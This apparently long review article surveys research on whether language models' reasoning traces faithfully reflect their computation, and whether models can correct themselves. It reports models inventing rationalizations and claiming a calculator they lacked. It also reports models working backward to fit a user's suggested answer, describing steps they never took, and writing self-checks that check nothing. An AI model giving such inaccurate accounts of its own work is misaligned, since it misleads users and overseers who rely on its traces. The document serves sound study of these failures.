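Omissions and rationalizations also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) separately asked models the two questions in pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answered Yes to both or No to both contradicted itself.

In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly wrote No, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again wrote No, this time arguing that one place is not meaningfully south of another when they are on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable if read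 without the other. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

The researchers tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias toward Yes or No on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5 percent, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4 percent. Reasoning models had much lower rates. R1's was 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04 percent.

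Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent. In the 2026 revision, the rates fell to between 0.04 and 13.5 percent after the researchers removed questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The researchers estimate that about 2 percent of the final data is still ambiguous. That is higher than the rates for the best models, so this experiment provides little evidence that those models rationalize their answers to ordinary factual questions.

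The contradictions might also arise because a change in wording leads a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Each trace could then still accurately report how the model reached its answer. In a typical model, changed facts were the only inconsistency in about half of the unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the changes tended to support the same answer both times. They also found that probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. Their best evidence is the 18 percent of unfaithful pairs in which the model kept its facts but changed its argument, as Gemini did.

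More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. With the smaller budget, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information, whereas with the larger one it wrote more and invented reasons for a Yes or a No.

### Calculations that the model described but didn't perform

To find out which calculation a model performed, researchers have to look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features," which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable ideas, such as "a number ending in 6." They traced how features influenced one another on a given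 prompt, then tested their findings by suppressing or replacing some of those features in the original model.

When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorized table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the results give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same two routes as before. The description is partly right, because the model did use the last digits, but it didn't carry a 1 or add the tens separately.

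Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns from human text how people explain addition. Training also shapes the network's own way of adding, but the model doesn't necessarily learn to describe it. A self-check may have the same problem, since a model can learn what a careful recalculation looks like from text by people who did one.

However, the prompt asked for a one-word answer first, and the explanation came afterward. In a reasoning trace, the model would write out the carrying steps before the answer and could then use them. The addition case therefore shows that a model can describe its calculation falsely, but it doesn't show that the schoolbook steps in a trace play no part in producing the answer.

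In another experiment, the misleading steps did come before the answer. The problem included the cosine of 23,423, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate directly. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think it was guessing, though they can't rule out some computation their method missed.

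They then told the model that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Inside the network, it had worked backward, dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it would use in the next step. Suppressing the features for "4," "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead.

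The comparison problem, which the model could solve, required the square root of 0.64. Here the model calculated the root from the number in the question and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, "despite some second-guessing along the way."

A self-check could fail in the same way as the cosine calculation. If the model treats its own candidate answer like the user's suggestion, it may choose intermediate values that lead back to that answer, and the check will always pass. In the invented trace about the hall, such a check would pass for 379 seats as well as for 369. Lindsey and colleagues did not study self-checks, so this is only a possibility.

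These cases prove that a model can write steps it didn't follow, but they don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied only one small model from 2024, which was not trained to write long reasoning traces.

The text alone sometimes gives strong evidence that a model skipped the work it describes. Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints"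 had ruled out every n larger than 1.

The text doesn't show the model examining the unlimited number of cases, although its final answer, n = 1, is right. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. The model seems not to have done the check, since it is hard to see how it could have examined all those cases silently. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developer in all three pairs the researchers compared.

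### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

An explanation can leave things out and still tell a reader something true about how the model makes decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They argue that tests based on hints or reasoning errors stop working as models improve, because the failures those tests rely on disappear. Dhoot's results suggest that simple hints still produce these failures.

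Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no decisions based on short profiles. For example, a model had to judge whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted its decision on a similar profile that differed in one or two details, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

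gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70 percent accurate without the explanation and 80 percent accurate with it, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or about 33 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Reasoning traces gave similar results to explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decision-making that explanations from other models lack.

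But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

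Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this.

Their measure also can't detect when a model gives a false description of how it calculated an answer. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 would help a reader predict its answers to other sums, even though it used a different method, because both methods usually give the same result. A high score for self-checks would therefore show that a trace helps readers predict what a model tends to decide, but not that the model carried out the checks it described.

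### What a trace would have to show

Barez and colleagues argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy explanations of a model's answers. They say a faithful explanation must be logically sound, contain reasons that affected the answer, and include every important cause. Faithfulness in the usual sense does not require sound logic.

They worry mainly about misplaced trust. They estimate that about a quarter of a sample of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make a model's reasoning interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). They recommend that people keep using traces to communicate with models, but use other methods, such as edits and interventions on activations, to confirm that the stated reasons affected the answer.

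Barez and colleagues also count silent recoveries from errors as unfaithful, because the written steps don't lead to the answer. In one example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. A trace may therefore omit real checks as well as include empty ones.

An earlier essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that traces don't always reflect how a model solved a problem but objects to dismissing them for that reason. As Arcuschin and colleagues summarize its argument, other methods of explaining models also have trouble with faithfulness, and their explanations are less expressive.

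Barez and colleagues disagree with METR less than the two titles suggest, because they want to use traces for different purposes. METR wants to detect complicated reasoning that a model can hardly do without writing it out, and an incomplete trace can be enough for that. Barez and colleagues want to know why a model gave a particular answer, which requires a trace without important omissions or inventions.

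Someone who relies on a self-check needs something close to the second standard, because they need to know whether the model tested this particular result. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A mistake in a check is a reason to doubt the answer, but the model may have written a flawless check to fit an answer it already had.

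## Can models correct themselves without outside feedback?

Asking a language model to review its own answer often doesn't improve the answer, and with the chat models of 2023 it usually lowered accuracy. Review works better when the answer is easy to test and the model can do the test reliably. Training can also make review more useful, largely by stopping the model from changing right answers.

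### Answer, critique, revise

In the usual experiment, researchers prompt a model to answer a question, then to criticize its answer, and then to answer again using the criticism. Some researchers combine the last two steps. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure intrinsic self-correction when the model has no answer key, tool, person or other model to tell it whether it was wrong.

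The second pass changes accuracy by a simple difference, in which both terms are shares of all questions:

change in accuracy = share going from wrong to right − share going from right to wrong

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that show how much the difference can leave out. Both models started with about 35 percent of their answers right. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

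| | Mistral Large, logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 234 | 400 |
| Right at first | 81 (34.6%) | 140 (35.0%) |
| Went from wrong to right | 76 (32.5%) | 51 (12.75%) |
| Went from right to wrong | 5 (2.1%) | 53 (13.25%) |
| Right at the end | 152 (65.0%) | 138 (34.5%) |

Mistral's accuracy rose by 30.3 points. Claude's fell by only half a point, even though 104 of its answers switched between right and wrong. Claude corrected 20 percent of its wrong answers and changed 38 percent of its right ones to wrong ones.

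A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose when it reviews its work. If it starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and changes one in 20 of them to wrong answers, it loses 4.5 right answers on average. To break even, it must correct 45 percent of its 10 original errors.

### The early gains

*Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan and colleagues, popularized a procedure in which one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it, then repeats the feedback and revision until it meets a stopping condition. The method needs three prompts and no training. It appealed to people because of the idea that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. Several studies at the time reported large improvements.

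Some earlier experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This made the second term in the formula zero by design. To find out where the improvements came from, Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, without it |
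|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every gain turned into a loss. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its mathematics answers, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The researchers conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. This differs from the common failure in reasoning traces, where a check usually leaves the answer unchanged, because here the critique often changed the answer, but not selectively enough.

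The wording of the prompt explains part of the drop in accuracy. One prompt told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer," which implies that there are some. Llama 2 fell from 62 to 43.5 percent on the mathematics problems when a prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58 percent when a prompt asked it to verify whether the answer was correct. For the better models, a neutral request to check did little harm but didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5 to 91 percent when asked to verify its answer, a difference of one question in 200.

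Huang and colleagues also found that Self-Refine's results on one task depended on a vague first prompt. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that it had to include all of them. In the feedback step, the model then had to identify the missing ones. In their replication, this raised the share of concepts included from 53 to 61.1 percent. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first answer included 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1 percent.

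In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same problems across the wider literature. They called an experiment unrealistic if it used the answer key, and unfair if the first answer was worse than it needed to be. Studies of toxic language, for example, often asked a model to remove harmful content from its response without initially telling it to avoid such content. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study up to May 2024 had shown successful self-correction from prompting alone on general tasks.

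The survey makes an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each person's birthplace separately. Models could improve their answers when the feedback was reliable, so the survey identifies the critique, where errors are detected, as the main obstacle.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

A task can be easy to check in principle and still defeat the model that has to do the checking. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 three kinds of problem for which a simple program can test any proposed solution:

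- the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24
- graph coloring, in which no two connected points may have the same color
- planning problems, most of them about stacking blocks

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticized it in response to a separate prompt. If it found fault, it tried again with access to all earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In almost every domain, accuracy fell below that of the first attempt, because GPT-4 rejected so many valid solutions that it lost more correct answers than it gained.

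The researchers then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that was always right, and performance improved substantially. Detailed criticism from the program often helped no more than just telling GPT-4 that its answer was wrong. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and was given the original question again until the program accepted a solution.

If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 percent. The program only has to identify a successful attempt. Much of the apparent learning from criticism in these setups was therefore repeated guessing, with a program that reliably picked out the correct answers.

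Stechly and colleagues doubt that the difference in difficulty between solving and checking matters to a language model. If a model mainly retrieves patterns similar to its training data, it may be no better at checking a coloring than at producing one. Their results support this view for GPT-4, but newer models have done much better on a similar problem.

### Where a second pass helps

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which self-correction had a reasonable chance of success. The logic formulas in the Mistral example are Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The clause "A or not B" holds if A is true or B is false. Finding a suitable combination can take a long search, but checking one only means going through the clauses in turn.

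The researchers also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after self-correction, in percent.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
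| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro column combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro for the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last.

On satisfiability, self-correction removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of the answers from right to wrong. Stechly and colleagues saw the reverse with GPT-4, which rejected too many valid solutions. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a model benefits from an easy test only once it can carry it out without many mistakes.

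Elsewhere the gains were smaller and less consistent. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, two models got slightly worse and the other three improved by 1 to 6 points. The researchers also tried three word games, where moves can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tripled its score in Wordle, from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Mistral's score stayed close to zero. In Codenames, a game about giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower than before. It changed its clue in almost 99 percent of turns, so it wasn't using the review to decide which clues needed replacing.

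To find out what the more successful tasks had in common, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the average gain was 0.65, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 for a similar rating of how much reasoning a task requires.

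These tendencies have clear exceptions. Accuracy rose by only 3.1 points on the task rated the most verifiable, which concerns sequences of brackets. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came from logic puzzles that the judges considered harder to verify than most other tasks. Movie recommendations, at the bottom of the list, scored low on both ratings, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points. For individual models, the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

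### Would a plain second attempt do as well?

Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with answering the question again. If a model answers the same prompt twice and the second answer replaces the first, both answers are equally likely to be right. On average, as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy should stay the same.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to 200 HLE questions, it corrected 22 wrong answers and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones. Only 5 answers were right both times. Two unrelated sets of guesses with the same accuracies would both be right on about 3 questions, so Claude's revised answers on this test were only slightly more related to its first answers than fresh guesses would have been.

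Repeated guessing can't explain the satisfiability results, where Mistral repaired 76 answers and spoiled 5. But the second attempt had better instructions than the first. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause, while the second told the model to act as a strict verifier and check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues took care to keep new information about the problem out of the second prompt, but it did contain a procedure for avoiding mistakes. A model given this procedure at the start might have made fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine.

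A fair test would include the checking procedure in the model's first prompt, or have the model start over with the same instructions but without its earlier answer. If accuracy rose as much as it did with self-review, the model would have benefited from working carefully rather than from reviewing its own solution.

Self-correction also takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate several answers and choose the most common one. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of voting with one version of GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems. Three answers per problem raised accuracy from 76.7 to 82.5 percent, and nine raised it to 88.2 percent. When several copies of the model criticized one another's answers instead, accuracy with nine responses was 83 percent. In the self-correction experiment, which used three calls to another version of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Stav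 and colleagues leave comparisons with voting to future work.

Other recent gains from self-correction also need such controls. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a range of models. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. But the starting score is below what guessing would give, so the later rounds may have supplied missing answers instead of correcting wrong ones. On GSM8K, Self-Refine reached 91.7 percent, while simply asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt reached 92 percent.

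In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) compared reflection with a plain retry. They asked eight models to invent trick questions that have an obvious but wrong answer, without copying published ones. Automatic judges accepted 59 of the first 256. In the reflection condition, the model explained what had gone wrong with each rejected question, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with some of that advice. In the retry condition, it wrote a replacement without these steps.

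The average share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. It could not have fallen, because the models replaced only questions that had already failed. When a new attempt failed too, it usually repeated the same kind of fault, such as copying a known puzzle. This happened in 89 percent of failed retries and in 84 to 85 percent of failed attempts that used advice. The models' reflections thus did little to help them avoid the fault they had just described. The models also had an advantage that intrinsic self-correction doesn't offer, because the judges told them which questions had failed.

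### Errors that a model fixes for someone else

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model must continue a reply that already begins by saying the answer is 3. One model corrected the user in the first version but ended its reply without correcting the error in the second.

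Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer in 56 percent of cases when the error is the user's, but in 36 percent when the error is its own, has a blind spot of about 0.35. The average blind spot across 14 chat models was 0.645, on errors that ranged from simple slips to faulty steps in long solutions. The models left many of their own errors uncorrected, even though they could correct such errors when the user made them.

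But Tsui inserted these errors, and the models might never have made them. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own text, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to catch. In at least 89 percent of cases, attributing the error to the user did not help.

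When the error is someone else's, the model is starting a new reply, but when the error is its own, the model is partway through a reply that looks finished. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who made the error. The critique prompts described earlier also give the model a new turn, so a tendency not to interrupt its own reply can't explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged their answers so badly when explicitly asked to.

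Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average, so a remark that often looks ceremonial can prompt a real correction. In two small models, Tsui also got more corrections by shifting the models' activations toward the state they are in when the user made the error. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, which suggests that it works through a different mechanism.

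Every case in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test could not show whether adding "Wait" also leads models to abandon right answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added a similar phrase to a mixture of right and wrong answers, their smallest model made right answers wrong at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Tsui's result shows that the word can trigger a correction, but not that the model can detect when one is needed.

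Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on." In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76 percent, even though most of the test problems were about mathematics and almost none of the training examples were.

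Small models may have a more basic limitation. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong solutions and the correct answers. The models wrote themselves hints that did not reveal the answers, then tried the questions again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with the answer in front of it is unlikely to succeed without it. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since writing a useful hint is a different skill from finding one's own mistake. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong.

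### Do stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes the "error depth hypothesis," that stronger models make fewer mistakes but ones that may be harder to fix. Weak models make many calculation errors, which they can find by rechecking, whereas strong models mostly go wrong by misunderstanding the problem.

The evidence comes from 500 of the more complicated GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions and asked that model to verify them and correct any errors.

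| Model | Accuracy at first | Errors corrected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

The intervals overlap widely, and DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more corrections. The breakdown by type of error is even weaker evidence, because each model classified its own mistakes. DeepSeek's shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a sample of nine. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two Llama models, where the larger model corrected a slightly larger share of its errors.

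The idea is plausible and fits Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models repaired a much smaller share of their errors on hard problems than on easy ones, although that comparison is between problems of different difficulty, not models of different strength.

Li also found that the model that detected more of its errors did not correct more of them. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 labeled 82 percent of its wrong solutions incorrect and Claude only 10 percent, yet Claude corrected slightly more. Claude may have solved many of the problems again from scratch without detecting its earlier errors. GPT-3.5's 82 percent is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions and did not measure how often the models labeled correct ones incorrect.

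### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, reports one of the first clear successes. Their method, SCoRe, trains a model on its own pairs of first and second attempts. The model corrects itself without feedback at test time (intrinsic self-correction), but its training used rewards that depend on correct answers.

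On the MATH competition problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5 percent for the original model. The share of answers it changed from right to wrong fell by more, from 15.8 percent to 1.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping right answers, which Huang and colleagues had identified as the key to successful self-correction. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the second attempt added 12.2 points, 9 more than for the original model.

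Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on ready-made pairs of wrong and right solutions. It became nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs it was given, but worse at improving its own than it had been before this training.

### What reasoning models change

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. A reasoning model comes close to doing this, because it can revise within a single trace before answering. Much of the earlier evidence that models can't correct themselves comes from chat models that couldn't revise before answering, so we shouldn't apply it to reasoning models without new tests.

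Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and some did better after their own errors than after the user's. Qwen3-14B can run with or without a long trace, which allows a direct comparison. After an error was inserted into its own output, it reached the right answer 12 percent of the time without a trace and 84 percent with one. Adding "Wait" raised the score without a trace to 87 percent. On this test, much of reasoning models' advantage seems to come from reconsidering their answers more readily.

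Reasoning models gain less from an extra round of criticism. Gemini Pro improved in every row of Stav and colleagues' table, but never by more than 3 points. Tie and colleagues report that reasoning models gain only a little and take much longer to run. Their results were mixed, however, because QwQ, a reasoning model, improved on most of the problem sets, and the model that gained least, DeepSeek-V3, is a chat model, though it learned some of its habits from the reasoning model R1.

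A small gain from another round of reflection may mean that the model has already caught the errors it can catch, or that it is repeating a check that missed errors the first time. In Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, first attempts were poor and left plenty of room for improvement, but the reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other models did.

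## Why would models learn to write checks that do no checking?

Models learn the wording of self-checks mostly from their training data, and rewarding correct answers does little to remove checks that do nothing. Experiments support both explanations, though mainly in small models. The sociological explanation, that an audience rewards the appearance of checking, has less support. Text that looks thoughtful can sway AI judges and people, but it is unclear whether their approval has ever taught a model to write empty checks.

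### Learning the words from training data

Reinforcement learning did not create self-checking phrases, because base models already use them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 problems from MATH and looked for such phrases in the responses. Nearly all the models reconsidered their work in some responses. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

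The phrases also varied by model family. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "verify again," Llama models tended to write "think again," and DeepSeek models never wrote "verify again." Liu and colleagues suspect this variation comes from differences in pretraining data.

R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did. To see whether this helped, the researchers took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and collected 100 responses to each. For nearly half of the questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without, while for the others they were more accurate. Reflection may still have helped where accuracy was no higher, because a model may reflect more in attempts that are already going badly.

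Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models by counting how often each model wrote it while solving mathematics problems. In the table, a model counts as using the word if it wrote "wait" at least once per 20,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that used "wait" afterward | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacked the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
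| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacked it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved at mathematics by a median of 42.9 percentage points without learning to write "wait" or substituting related phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check." They may have checked their work in other words, but these phrases evidently aren't necessary for large gains.

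The models in different rows also differ in their data and training methods. OLMo-3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released versions from every stage of its training. It wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. DeepSeek's base model already used similar language, so R1-Zero's training probably caused the spike in "wait" by amplifying something the model had learned earlier.

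A phrase that a model has copied can still indicate an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, with and without an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1 percent of the beginnings with an error and 19.9 percent of those without one. Afterward, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The gap grew from about 27 to 48 percentage points, so "wait" became a better sign of an error even as it became more common. The test doesn't show whether the model went on to fix the error.

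### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Imitation explains how the words get into a trace, but whether they stay depends on later training. *Know When to Stop* (2026) notes that the standard form of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, gives every token in an output the same credit.

In the earlier example, a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 outputs, so each correct output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If an empty check appears in half of each group (2 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones), the upward pushes (2 × 1.73) and the downward pushes (6 × 0.58) cancel, so training neither encourages nor discourages the check. A check that repairs errors would appear more often in correct outputs, and training would make it more common.

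If all 16 outputs are correct, they all score zero, and the question doesn't influence how the model writes. This may help empty checks persist on easy problems, where Kang and colleagues found that models returned to their answers most often.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that GRPO can assign credit more precisely than it appears to. When several outputs begin with the same words, the shared beginning gets credit based on all their results, while each continuation gets credit based only on its own. In principle, this could credit a useful passage separately from the rest of a trace. But it works only for text that several outputs share, which probably excludes most checks late in a long trace.

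Liu and colleagues found that GRPO can favor longer wrong answers because its original formula divides an output's effect on training by its length. If one wrong output has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the longer one is penalized a quarter as much. When the researchers removed this division and a related adjustment, wrong answers became substantially shorter and performance did not drop.

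This feature may not explain R1-Zero's long traces. Its wrong responses averaged 8,206 characters, about 65 percent longer than its right ones, which averaged 4,965. But its base model's wrong responses were already 67 percent longer than its right ones. Wrong answers also tend to come from harder problems, which need more text.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) directly tested how outcome rewards affect traces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer, and then examined the traces using two measures.

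Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on having the whole trace. The researchers used early answering after each token and compared the result with what the full trace gave:

causal importance = average over all cuts of D(p at the cut, p with the full trace)

Here p is the probability of the model's final answer, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer wherever the trace stopped.

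Sufficiency measures whether a reader could work out the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini infer it twice, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two inferred answers match and 0 if they don't.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry problems, the traces began to include specific line equations and intersections. In a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans without the intermediate grids.

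Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason was on average 5 points less accurate than the version that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Training thus produced useful text only where the model needed it, and left idle text in place elsewhere.

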